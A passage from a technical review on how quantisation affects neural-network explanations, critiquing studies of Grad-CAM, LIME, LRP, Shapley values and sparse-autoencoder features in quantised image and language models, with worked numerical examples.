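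LIME uses randomly altered copies of the image, so running it twice on the same network can give two different maps. Rabbi and colleagues do not report the random seeds, the number of copies or the correlation between repeated runs, so they have not shown how much of the disagreement comes from quantisation.

This could matter a good deal for EfficientNet-B0. Suppose two LIME maps share the same underlying pattern and each has its own random error, with k times the variance of the pattern. Their expected correlation is then about

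1 / (1 + k)

With k = 3.4, the correlation would be 0.23 even if the network had not changed, which is about the same as the 8-bit result. Using the same random copies for every version of the network would have made the errors partly match and raised the correlation.

DenseNet161's LIME correlation of 0.987 shows that random error was small for that network, or that the runs used the same random copies of each image. It does not show that random error was small for EfficientNet-B0. Noise hides a weak pattern more easily, and MobileNetV2's original LIME maps, for example, scored only 0.056 on the faithfulness test. Grad-CAM has no random sampling, so EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM correlation of 0.670 is better evidence that the network changed. Running LIME twice on the full-precision network with different seeds would provide the missing baseline for random error.

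### Images whose label changed

Rabbi and colleagues separately examined images that the original network classified correctly but the quantised one did not. For these, the average Grad-CAM correlation was negative for every architecture, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05 at 8 bits and from −0.59 to −0.17 at 4 bits. The top-20% overlap was generally below 0.12, which is about chance level. They conclude that a changed label usually comes with a shift in the visual evidence.

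There may be a simpler explanation if each map was for the class its own network predicted, since one map would then explain "pizza" and the other "steak". Training a two-class network pushes the class scores in opposite directions, so evidence for one class tends to be evidence against the other. Suppose four regions contribute 3, 1, −1 and −2 to the pizza score and −3, −1, 1 and 2 to the steak score. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the pizza map is (3, 1, 0, 0) and the steak map is (0, 0, 1, 2). Their correlation is −0.74, although both come from the same network.

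Drawing both maps for the same class would remove this effect. If the correlation were still negative, the network would have switched to different evidence. If it became strongly positive, the more likely explanation would be that the evidence was nearly balanced between classes and a small change in the weights changed the prediction.

### Earlier studies that also rounded activations

Two earlier studies covered networks that round both their weights and their activations, and so have no useful true gradient. In *Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment*, Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin (2023) avoided gradients. In *Quantization Effects on Neural Networks Perception*, Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2024) used a simulated copy of the network that lets gradients through.

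| Study | Rounded values | Map | Gradient used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and colleagues | Weights and activations, 8-bit | EigenCAM | None |
| Kerkouri and colleagues | Weights and activations, 16-bit and 8-bit | Grad-CAM++ | Surrogate |
| Rabbi and colleagues | Weights, 8-bit and 4-bit | Grad-CAM | Exact |
| Rabbi and colleagues | Weights, 8-bit and 4-bit | LIME | None |

EigenCAM displays the first principal component of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, which is the pattern that accounts for the most variation among them. It needs only a forward pass, so it can run on a real 8-bit network. But it does not use the class score, so it tends to show the dominant object in the image and cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

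Rogers and colleagues compared four networks from the PyTorch library with their 8-bit versions on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the root-mean-square difference between each network's map and its 8-bit version's map in grey levels, probably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The difference averaged 29 for ResNet18 and between 80 and 97 for MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2. Among the 5% of images with the largest differences, the averages were 144 to 167. They concluded that the quantised networks were probably using different features.

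Some of those differences could come from EigenCAM. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so unless the software fixes it, a tiny change in the activations can turn a map into its own negative. If a map's grey levels are spread evenly, the root-mean-square difference between the map and its negative is 255/√3, or about 147. Two unrelated maps of this kind would differ by 255/√6, or about 104. The most different pairs therefore look more like inverted copies than unrelated maps. Checking whether the maps in these pairs have a strongly negative correlation would settle this.

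On the 5% subset, insertion area minus deletion area fell after quantisation for three of the four networks, from 37.1 to 30.5 percentage points for MobileNetV3, from 12.2 to 9.6 for MobileNetV2 and from 9.9 to 8.7 for ResNet18. ShuffleNetV2's rose from 0.0 to 2.3. Rogers and colleagues describe ResNet18's insertion score as higher after quantisation, but their tables give 9.244% for the quantised version and 10.464% for the original. They also report that the quantised networks' maps located the labelled object better, but the improvement was at most 0.106 percentage points, which is too small to support that claim without an estimate of its random error.

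Kerkouri and colleagues ran six networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently at each position. PyTorch's simulated rounding supplied the surrogate gradient. Only the rounding steps between the last convolution and the class score affect that gradient, and a slope of 1 is a good approximation for an 8-bit step, so the surrogate is unlikely to explain large differences. The correlations with the full-precision maps were:

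| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

EfficientNet-B0 was again the most sensitive network, followed by DenseNet-121. However, the larger DenseNet-161 was among the most stable in the tests by Rabbi and colleagues. They attribute its stability to its dense connections, which pass every layer's output to later layers, but DenseNet-121 has these too. The difference could come from rounding the activations or from having 1,000 classes instead of two.

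A 16-bit grid is about 256 times finer than an 8-bit one over the same range, so its rounding errors should be negligible. Yet VGG-16's correlation was 0.88 at both widths, and EfficientNet-B0's was only 0.75 at 16 bits. Something else in the conversion, such as badly chosen ranges that clip large activations, probably changed these maps.

Kerkouri and colleagues also compared the maps with the objects that a separate program marked as visually prominent. They scaled each map to sum to 1 and added up the smaller of the two values at every pixel. The similarities reported for ResNet-50 cannot all be right. Similarity to the marked objects rose from 0.35 at full precision to 0.64 at 16 bits, which would suggest that quantisation moved the map towards the object. But the full-precision and 16-bit maps had a similarity of 0.96 to each other, so their scores against any third map can differ by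 at most 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 on average. Even a correct score would measure resemblance to human attention rather than faithfulness to the network, and the study has no deletion or insertion test of faithfulness.

### Neurons and features in language models

Research on quantised language models is less developed. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of tools for reverse-engineering these models' internal mechanics as still "preliminary". *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus et al., 2026) found that quantisation lowered the faithfulness of models' written explanations of their own answers by up to 3.9%. These explanations do not use gradients.

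In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad counted the salient neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of five models answering yes-or-no questions from one dataset, BoolQ. They classed a neuron as salient if its integrated-gradients score was above 80% of the highest score in its layer.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
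| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Singh and Sajjad conclude that quantisation makes predictions depend on more neurons in smaller models and fewer in larger ones, with Llama-2-7B as an exception. Five models are too few to establish such a rule. Almost all of the drop in Mistral-7B's neuron count at 4 bits came from its first block, where the count fell from 513 to 142. The middle block's count rose slightly.

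The counts also cannot measure agreement, because they do not record which neurons were salient. A model could have 1,000 salient neurons before quantisation and 1,000 entirely different ones afterwards. Because the threshold is 80% of the maximum score, a change in one neuron's score can also change whether others count as salient. If three neurons score 10, 9 and 8.5, all three exceed the threshold. If the first neuron's score rises to 12, only that neuron does, although the other two contribute as much as before.

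Unexpectedly, the 4-bit version gives more accurate gradients than the 8-bit version. The 4-bit format stores rounded weights but computes in 16-bit floating point, so its gradients are exact apart from ordinary floating-point error. The 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), also rounds most activations while the model runs, so its gradients depend on a substitute slope for the rounding step, which is a fairly good approximation at 8 bits.

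Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared individual features in original and quantised models. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many patterns, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. Duan ran both models on the same text, used the same autoencoder for both, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two models was sufficiently correlated. In Gemma-2-2B, rounding the weights to 7 bits improved perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, but degraded 18.7% of the active features. At 6 bits, perplexity improved under one way of measuring it, but only 51.3% of the active features survived.

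This is strong evidence that good predictions do not guarantee agreement. It does not show that an explanation of the quantised model would be unfaithful, because the autoencoder learned its patterns from the full-precision model. The quantised model might carry much of the same information in a form that those patterns no longer fit. Training a new autoencoder on the quantised model would help distinguish features that were lost from those that only changed form.

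### Gradients through 4-bit activations

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested a gradient-based ranking in models whose activations really were rounded to 4 bits. They wanted to know which attention heads, the units that move information between words, were responsible for the damage. For each head they calculated

score = (a_full − a_quant) · ∂ℓ/∂a

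where a_full and a_quant are the head's output in the original and quantised models, and ℓ is the log-probability of the correct answer. The score estimates how much ℓ would rise if the head's original output were put back. The gradient passes through the rounding steps with a straight-through estimator.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu then put the original outputs back and measured the real effect. In a task where the model must recall which value belongs to a key, restoring the 30 highest-ranked heads recovered 71% of the lost log-probability in Qwen3-4B (which has 1,152 heads), 74% in Llama-3.2-3B (672 heads) and 59% in Qwen3-1.7B (448 heads). They had ranked the heads on separate examples, so the surrogate gradient evidently carried useful information about the group. In a related test, keeping the ten top-ranked heads at 8 bits recovered 23–34% of the lost accuracy. Keeping ten random heads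 at 8 bits recovered nothing in the two Qwen models and about half as much in Llama.

The individual scores were less reliable. They added up to more than the total loss, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu used them only for ranking. A straight-line estimate can overshoot in an ordinary network too, so the estimator is not necessarily the cause. Among the 12 highest-ranked heads for the recall task, at most two in any model helped when restored alone. In a simpler copying task, between seven and 11 of the 12 did. A high gradient score therefore did not show whether a head mattered by itself or only together with others.

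Outliers affect how well a substitute slope works in these models. The step size for each word is one seventh of its largest activation, and anything smaller than half a step becomes zero. Before rounding, Sathyanarayanan and Xu applied a rotation that spreads unusually large activations over many values. In one layer type of Qwen3-1.7B, the rotation reduced the largest activation from an average of 28 times the root-mean-square value to 3.7 times. Without the rotation, values below about twice the root-mean-square therefore become zero. With it, only those below about 0.27 times do, which is roughly a fifth of the values if activations are normally distributed. A slope of 1 poorly describes a layer that sets almost all values to zero, so a gradient map of a 4-bit model depends on whether the model rotates its activations.

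### Token attributions and ternary models

A map for a language model usually scores each token, a word or part of a word, in the input. *Fine-Grained Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision Language Models* (2026) calculates such scores, but for the quantisation error instead of the answer. It defines the error as

G(x) = f(x, w) − f(x, w_q)

where w and w_q are the original and rounded weights, and applies integrated gradients to G between a rounded copy of the input and the input itself. The scores guide the choice of rounding. They add up to the change in error between those two inputs, so an error that is equally large at both receives no attribution. A high score marks a token to which the error is sensitive, which need not be a token that supports the quantised model's answer.

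Studies of agreement between token maps would also need to account for how easily token rankings change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a test with ten versions of one language model, made by adding small random noise to the weights. The test ranked tokens by the average attention they received. Across ten sentences, the rank correlation between versions averaged 0.637, and "extremely" and "poor" swapped places in half of the comparisons. The test used attention scores rather than gradients, and random noise rather than rounding. Still, a correlation of about 0.6 after quantisation might reflect only a slight change in the model's weights, so researchers should report a noise baseline beside it.

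Ternary language models restrict each weight to −1, 0 or +1. *BitNet b1.58*, the best-known design, divides each weight by the average absolute weight, rounds the result, and clips it to between −1 and 1 (*BitHEP*, 2025). For the weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.7, the average absolute weight is 0.55 and the ternary weights are 1, 0, 1 and −1.

These models round the inputs of their ternary layers to 8 bits, although their names and descriptions emphasise the weights and can make them look weight-only. *BitHEP* describes this rounding, and *Implementation and Evaluation of BitNet Inference on a CGLA by Signed-Int4 Instructions* (Ando and Nakashima, 2026) confirms it for BitNet b1.58. A gradient map therefore needs a straight-through estimator for the activations.

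No published work appears to test gradient-based token attributions in a ternary language model. Agreement with a full-precision original's attributions would be hard to define, because these models usually train with ternary weights from the start and have no such original. A researcher could still test faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring tokens and comparing the drop in the probability of the model's answer with the drop from removing the same number of tokens at random.

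## Quantising a network so that its explanations are preserved

To preserve a quantised network's original explanations, engineers can change the network instead of the explanation method. They can store sensitive layers at higher precision, or add a term to the training loss that rewards particular attribution maps. Published experiments show that such training can bring maps closer to the original network's, but there is much less evidence that the resulting maps are faithful to the quantised network.

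### Keeping early layers at higher precision

Chung, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, looked for the layers where rounding damages explanations most. They quantised VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 to 4 bits layer by layer, starting at the input. After each step they computed Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP maps for 500 ImageNet images and compared them with the maps from the full-precision network. They also measured how far each layer's activations had moved from their original values.

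The activation error grew most in the deeper layers of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 and in the middle layers of VGG-16, but errors in the early layers degraded the maps most. Chung and colleagues therefore suggest keeping early layers at higher precision and compressing later ones more, though they did not build and test such a network. Their "fidelity" measure is a map's agreement with the full-precision map.

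The order of quantisation could make early layers look more important. Suppose rounding each layer adds an independent error to the map, with the same variance as the original map. After k layers have been quantised, the correlation with the original map is then 1/√(1 + k), or 0.71, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45 for the first four. The first layer appears to lower the correlation by 0.29 and the fourth by only 0.05, although each adds the same amount of error. Quantising one layer at a time while leaving the rest in full precision would avoid this problem.

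The activation errors are also hard to compare between layers, because Chung and colleagues adjusted them for the number of activations but not for the size of those activations. For example, an error of 0.5 is only 10% of a typical activation of 5, while a smaller error of 0.2 is 20% of a typical activation of 1. The errors in later layers may therefore have been larger only in absolute terms.

Keeping the early layers at higher precision is still reasonable, since engineers already do it to protect accuracy. *InfoQ* (2025) describes it as a widely accepted rule of thumb that early layers are sensitive, and finds that its own method gives them more bits. In ResNet-18, the first five convolutions hold only about 1.3% of the weights, so storing them in 8 bits instead of 4 would barely enlarge the file. But they perform about a third of the multiplications, so the main drawback would be slower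 inference.

The number of bits a layer needs depends on its sensitivity to rounding as well as its importance. *Mix-QViT* (2025) scores the layers of image transformers on both. When importance alone determined the bits, accuracy could drop significantly, because some of the less important layers were sensitive to rounding.

*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) chooses each layer's bit width to preserve counterfactual explanations rather than attributions. A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would alter the decision. For example, a bank might use a full-precision model to find that an extra £2,000 of income would turn a refusal into an approval. That advice is useless if the quantised model would still output a refusal. The method gives each layer 2, 3, 4 or 8 bits and trains that choice so that the original counterfactuals still change the decision after quantisation.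 It uses straight-through gradients to adjust the quantiser's settings.

Counterfactuals are easier to check than saliency maps, because one forward pass through the quantised model shows whether the change still alters its decision. If it does, the explanation holds for both models, though the change may no longer be the smallest one that works. In a loan application, for example, an extra £1,000 might be enough for the quantised model even if the counterfactual specifies more.

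### Why LRP may look robust

Of the three methods that Chung and colleagues tested, LRP changed least under quantisation. They do not specify which LRP rule they used, and this matters because some rules barely respond to a network's later layers. The "z⁺" rule, for instance, passes back only positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ([aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [aₖwₖⱼ]⁺) × Rⱼ

where [ ]⁺ replaces negative values with zero. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, repeated steps of this kind converge to a single pattern, whatever relevance scores they start from. They then started from random scores at the last layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. By the time the scores had travelled back to the early layers, two random starts gave nearly the same pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

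If randomising the last layer's scores hardly changes a map, rounding that layer will hardly change it either. In the earlier two-neuron example with the 60/40 split, suppose quantisation moved all the relevance from one output neuron to the other. Three layers down, the old and new maps would still have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. The rule would appear extremely robust even though the basis for the network's output had reversed.

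The z⁺ rule alone could also produce the early-layer result. Its map depends mainly on the early layers, so agreement would fall while those layers were being quantised and then level off.

LRP's basic rule avoids this weakness. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, it gives the same map as gradient × input, which depends on the later layers. If Chung and colleagues used the basic rule, LRP's stability needs another explanation. Multiplying by the pixel values, which preserves the image's outline, may not be enough to explain it, because integrated gradients does something similar and was less stable.

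Some practitioners use the basic rule for a network's final dense layers and a rule that favours positive contributions for its convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16 this mixture let the dense layers brighten or dim whole regions of the map but not change the details within them. The mixture did not solve the problem in ResNet-50.

Running the parameter-randomisation test on the later layers would show whether LRP's stability under quantisation is evidence that the explanation survived. If the correlation with the original map is 0.95 with random weights and 0.96 after quantisation, the second figure provides almost no such evidence.

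### Training the compressed network to match the original's maps

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, train a compressed network to reproduce the original's maps as well as to give correct answers. They minimise

L + β × Σⱼ ‖ Mₛ⁽ʲ⁾/‖Mₛ⁽ʲ⁾‖ − Mₜ⁽ʲ⁾/‖Mₜ⁽ʲ⁾‖ ‖

where L is the usual training loss, Mₛ⁽ʲ⁾ and Mₜ⁽ʲ⁾ are the compressed and original networks' maps at layer j, and β sets the weight of the matching term. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall brightness. The penalty for a layer is 0 if the maps have the same proportions and √2 if they highlight entirely separate regions.

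The experiments used Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer of VGG16, for the class that the original network ranked highest. The most successful version also dropped randomly chosen channels from the maps during training. Park and colleagues compared maps with hand-drawn object outlines in 1,449 photographs, counting only the images that each network classified correctly. Their overlap score is the percentage chance that a pixel inside the outline scores higher than one outside it, so a random map would get 50.

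| Compression | Weights (millions) | Overlap without matching | Overlap with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.22 | 88.79 | – |
| Distillation | 0.29 | 78.74 | 88.06 |
| Pruning whole filters | 3.27 | 79.98 | 88.34 |
| Pruning single weights | 0.53 | 84.13 | 88.45 |

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one's outputs. Matching the maps also raised the distilled network's mean average precision, a measure of classification quality, from 76.91 to 80.86. Changing only the map would not have raised precision, so the network itself must have changed.

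However, overlap with an object's outline does not measure faithfulness. If a distilled network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water and would score badly. The results for other explanation methods are more informative, because the training did not target them. Matching recovered 93% of the overlap that Grad-CAM had lost through distillation, but only 50% for LRP with the z⁺ rule and 73–77% for two related methods. Part of the improvement therefore seems specific to the map the network was trained to produce. Park and colleagues warn that their method can give "a false sense of security".

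They tested only pruning and distillation, though they mention quantisation as another possible use. Their loss needs a map that the software can differentiate, so with quantised activations the loss itself would need surrogate gradients. Calculating the map requires a surrogate gradient if a rounding step lies between the chosen layer and the class score. Updating the weights of earlier layers requires one at every rounding step on the way back to those layers.

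A perfect match between surrogate maps can then hide a difference in behaviour. Suppose the original network computes 2x₁ + x₂, so its gradient map is (2, 1). Two possible quantised versions are

sign(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) and sign(2x₁ + x₂ − 2.5)

Two sign neurons can have the same weights, (2, 1), but different thresholds, 1.5 and 2.5. With the identity straight-through estimator, both have the map (2, 1), so the matching loss is zero for both. Both also output +1 at the input (1, 1). Setting x₂ to 0 leaves the output at +1 if the threshold is 1.5 but flips it to −1 if the threshold is 2.5. Because the matching loss is the same for both thresholds, minimising it does not move the threshold from one to the other.

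### Map matching in quantised networks

Kim, Kim and Kang (2026), in *SynQ*, applied map matching to quantised networks to improve accuracy rather than to preserve explanations. They quantise a network without its training data, using 5,120 synthetic images generated from the original network. The loss includes the squared difference between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps. For ResNet-18 with 3-bit weights and activations, this term alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 43.63% to 48.26%. Matching the feature maps directly, without Grad-CAM's weights, gave 46.77%.

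The full method also reduced the distance between the quantised and original maps by 17–18%, to nearly the level that other methods reached with real images. But it filters noise out of the synthetic images and ignores unreliable labels too, so matching may not account for the whole reduction. The distance measures agreement between the maps, and the original's map may poorly describe the quantised network, which has lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy. If Kim and colleagues quantised every layer in the same way, the inputs to the final classifier would also be rounded, and the quantised network's Grad-CAM weights would depend on a surrogate slope at 3 bits, where the approximation is rough.

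*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) builds the explanation map into the network, so producing it takes only a forward pass and no surrogate gradients. The network divides a medical image into 196 patches and scores each patch for each class at two depths. The class score is a weighted average of these patch scores, so the weighted scores add up to it exactly. During 8-bit quantisation-aware training, an optional loss penalises differences between the maps at the two depths, and between the quantised map and the map from an unrounded copy of the network with the same weights.

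Conversion to real 8-bit arithmetic preserved the maps almost equally well with and without the extra loss. The average rank correlation between maps before and after conversion was 0.9947 with the loss and 0.9939 without it. Because the network already simulated 8-bit rounding before conversion, these figures do not show that the quantised network's maps agree with those of a network trained in full precision.

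The maps were also poor at showing which patches mattered. Insertion area minus deletion area was 0.023 with or without the extra loss, compared with 0 for random scores. In a closely related version of the network, the built-in map scored 0.025, while a method that combines gradients with the network's attention weights scored 0.144. One likely reason is that attention mixes information between patches before the network scores them. A patch's score can then reflect other parts of the image, and removing that patch can change the scores of other patches.

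Angelakis also measured whether the map loss worked against classification. In 45.9% of training batches, the two gradients pointed in partly opposite directions. The closely related version handles this by removing the conflicting part of the map gradient u before updating the weights:

u − (u · g / ‖g‖²) × g

where g is the classification gradient. If g is (1, 0) and u is (−0.6, 0.8), the result is (0, 0.8), which no longer opposes g. Compared with simply adding the losses, this made the maps more stable under slight noise. It also made the 20% of patches with the highest scores better at reproducing the prediction on their own. Seven other measures, including deletion and insertion, showed no significant change.

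A randomisation check in the same study shows that a high cosine similarity can be misleading. After Angelakis replaced all the network's weights with random ones, its maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, because both sets were smooth and positive, but the rank correlation was −0.163. Park and colleagues relied partly on cosine similarity to measure agreement, so their figures would be easier to interpret with a similar check.

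### Combining saliency guidance with quantisation

Saliency-guided training does not need an original map to copy. At each step, the software ranks the pixels by gradient, replaces the lowest-ranked ones with random values to make an altered image x̃, and minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

The KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities move when those pixels change, and λ sets its weight. The network therefore learns to ignore pixels that have little importance according to its gradient.

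In principle, this penalty suits quantised networks because it depends on the network's actual outputs, even when the pixel ranking comes from a surrogate gradient. If the outputs stay the same when the low-ranked pixels change, the network does not need those pixels and their low ranking is correct, however crude the gradient. The penalty does not check the order of the remaining pixels, so their ranking could still be wrong.

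Two studies from 2024 combine this training with PACT, a quantisation method that learns the value at which to clip activations. Rezabeyk, Beigzad and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Assisted Quantization for Neural Networks*, used small networks with two convolutional layers. Accuracy on MNIST digits was 99.46% at full precision, 98.70% with both layers at 4 bits and 90.19% with both at 2 bits. On Fashion-MNIST clothing images, accuracy at the same settings was 93.60%, 90.35% and 83.86%. They judged by eye that the saliency maps became less clear with fewer bits. They compared only bit widths, so the results do not show what the saliency guidance contributed.

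The paper tests the maps numerically only by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the loss of accuracy, and it contradicts itself about the result. According to one passage, accuracy fell more in the more heavily quantised networks, and this is a sign of worse maps. But according to the graph's caption, accuracy fell more in the 4-bit network, and this is a sign of better maps.

Maleki, Lavaei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized and Interpretable Learning Scheme for Deep Neural Networks in Classification Task*, compared PACT with and without saliency guidance. Guidance raised accuracy from 99.23% to 99.35% on MNIST at 8 bits, and from 75.55% to 76.12% on CIFAR-10 at 4 bits. These gains are 12 and 57 more images classified correctly out of 10,000, and without repeated training runs they could be due to chance. The only evidence on explanations is one graph for MNIST, in which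 the guided network lost accuracy faster as more pixels were masked. Maleki and colleagues conclude that the guided network had learned more salient features.

A faster loss of accuracy could also mean that the guided network is more sensitive to image damage in general. Removing pixels in random order would distinguish the two possibilities. For example, one network's accuracy might fall to 60% when the highest-ranked pixels are removed and to 90% when the same number of random pixels are removed, while another's falls to 50% and 55%. The second network has the steeper curve, but removing its highest-ranked pixels lowers accuracy by only 5 points more than removing random ones, compared with 30 points for the first. MNIST is also an easy test, because most of each image is black background that almost any method will rank low. Rezabeyk and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not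 hold for images with varied backgrounds.

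## Attribution without gradients

Software can explain a quantised network's output without gradients by altering the input, running the network on each altered copy and recording how the score changes. This works on an integer-only device and avoids the straight-through estimator. But different methods alter the input in different ways, so they can divide the credit between features differently.

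### Dividing the credit for one jump

The simplest method sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. The sign neuron f(x) = sign(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 2 and setting x₂ to 0 leaves it unchanged, so the attributions are (2, 0).

Removing one feature at a time fails when features can substitute for each other. The neuron sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 2.5) outputs +1 if at least three of its five features are on. With all five on, removing any one leaves four, so the output stays at +1 and every feature gets an attribution of 0, although switching them all off lowers the output by 2.

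Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by removing features in groups. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in group S keep their values. With d features, the attribution to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where S runs over all groups without i. This equals the average change when feature i switches on, if the features switch on one by one in random order. In the five-feature neuron, the third feature to switch on always flips the output. Each feature is third in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 0.4. In the sign neuron, x₁ causes the flip in both possible orders, so the Shapley values are (2, 0).

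LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. It also gives (2, 0) if each feature in the copies is either fully on or fully off, because the output over those four inputs is exactly 2x₁ − 1.

Splitting the jump in proportion to the weights, as in the earlier treatment of integrated gradients, gives (4/3, 2/3), which also sums to 2. The two methods differ in how they define contribution. Shapley values compare inputs in which each feature is either on or off, where x₂ never affects the output. The weight split follows a path on which both features rise together, and x₂ supplies a third of the rise in the weighted sum. Both definitions are defensible, since x₂ can affect the output at intermediate values. For example, if x₁ is 0.6, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 flips the output.

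Even Shapley values depend on what replaces the missing features. Many versions replace them with random values instead of a fixed baseline, and define v(S) as the average output. If each input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the sign neuron's average output is 0. Fixing x₁ alone at 1 raises the average to 1, and fixing x₂ alone at 1 raises it to 0.5.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
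| Removing one feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Splitting the jump by weight | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Shapley, random values from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The last row sums to 1 because its attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average. Anyone who publishes such attributions should therefore state what replaced the missing features.

### Forward passes and flat responses

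The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. The last column of this table is for a 224 × 224 image divided into 196 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels.

| Method | Forward passes for d features | For 196 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | d + 1 | 197 |
| LIME without a complexity penalty | At least d + 1 | At least 197 |
| Shapley, 100 random orders | About 100 × d | About 19,600 |
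| Shapley, exact | 2ᵈ | About 10⁵⁹ |

A device that classifies 1,000 images a second would need about 20 seconds for 100 random orders.

Jumps in the output make such samples less informative. Suppose the output is a single sign step that flips when at least half of the 196 blocks are present, and all blocks matter equally. In each random order, exactly one block flips the output and gets all the credit. After 100 orders, an average of about 118 blocks would still have a score of zero. A real-valued final layer makes the class score less coarse, but removing a small patch has no effect unless it changes some value after the first rounding step.

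Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, found large errors in sampled Shapley values. They applied SHAP, a software package that estimates these values, to a network that classifies handwritten digits. With 10,000 samples, 57% of the pixels that scored above their relevance cutoff had no connection to the hidden layer. With a million samples, the share was still 37%, and the average computing time rose from 4.7 to 174 seconds. They attribute the errors to SHAP treating the network as a black box. Sampling error is a more specific explanation, because a disconnected pixel's exact Shapley value is zero when the replacement values are independent of the other pixels.

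Random variation between LIME runs may account for some of the low agreement scores that Rabbi and colleagues reported. The method also misleads when a linear model fits the network badly. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) cites a warning from LIME's developers that the method does not measure its own fidelity. For example, the neuron sign(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) outputs +1 only if both features are on. The best linear fit to its four on/off inputs gives each feature a weight of 1, which looks sensible but leaves a third of the variation in the output unexplained. Publishing the unexplained share with the map would warn readers of the poor fit.

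Altered images can also be unrealistic. For example, a face with its lower half blacked out could look like a person in a black mask, and a mask checker's response to it would then do little to explain its response to the original photograph. Repeating the test with a blurred patch or a patch from another photograph would show whether the ranking depends on the replacement.

### Maps made from activations

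Score-CAM takes the class score into account, unlike Eigen-CAM, the one-pass method that Rogers and colleagues used on 8-bit networks. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by the result. The network then scores each masked image, and these scores determine each feature map's weight in the final heat map. A layer with 512 feature maps therefore takes about 512 extra passes. Score-CAM also needs the layer's activations, which a deployed device may not expose.

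If a binarised layer outputs only ±1, some of its feature maps may have the same value in every cell. Score-CAM can't rescale these maps without dividing by zero, so the software has to skip them, even if they affect the class score.

Score-CAM avoids the surrogate gradient, but it can also be sensitive to the scale of the class scores, because a common version turns them into weights with a softmax. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying both scores by four leaves every prediction the same but changes the weights to 0.98 and 0.02, so the heat map shows little more than one feature map. Galloway and colleagues found a roughly fourfold difference in scale between the logits of a BNN and a full-precision network.

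### BNNs as logical circuits

If a BNN's inputs are also binary, the whole network is a Boolean function, a rule that assigns an output to each combination of on/off inputs. This makes exact attribution possible in principle. With binary inputs, the sign neuron outputs +1 when x₁ is on and −1 when it is off.

A table of all combinations would have 2ᵈ rows, so researchers compile the network into a smaller form, such as a binary decision diagram. This is a flow chart that tests one input after another and merges branches that continue in the same way. For the five-feature neuron, the diagram only has to track how many features have been on so far. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that a neuron which needs at least k of n inputs has a diagram with on the order of k × (n − k) nodes. For 256 inputs and a threshold of 128, that is about 16,000 nodes, compared with 2²⁵⁶ table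 rows.

Combining the neurons is harder. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile each neuron separately, connect the results as the neurons are connected in the network, and convert the whole into a circuit that supports fast calculations. They tested this on a small convolutional network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 16 × 16 binary images. Its weights were real-valued, but its activations were binary. They trained it with smooth activations, then replaced these with step functions, so training needed no straight-through estimator. The network classified 98.74% of test images correctly, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

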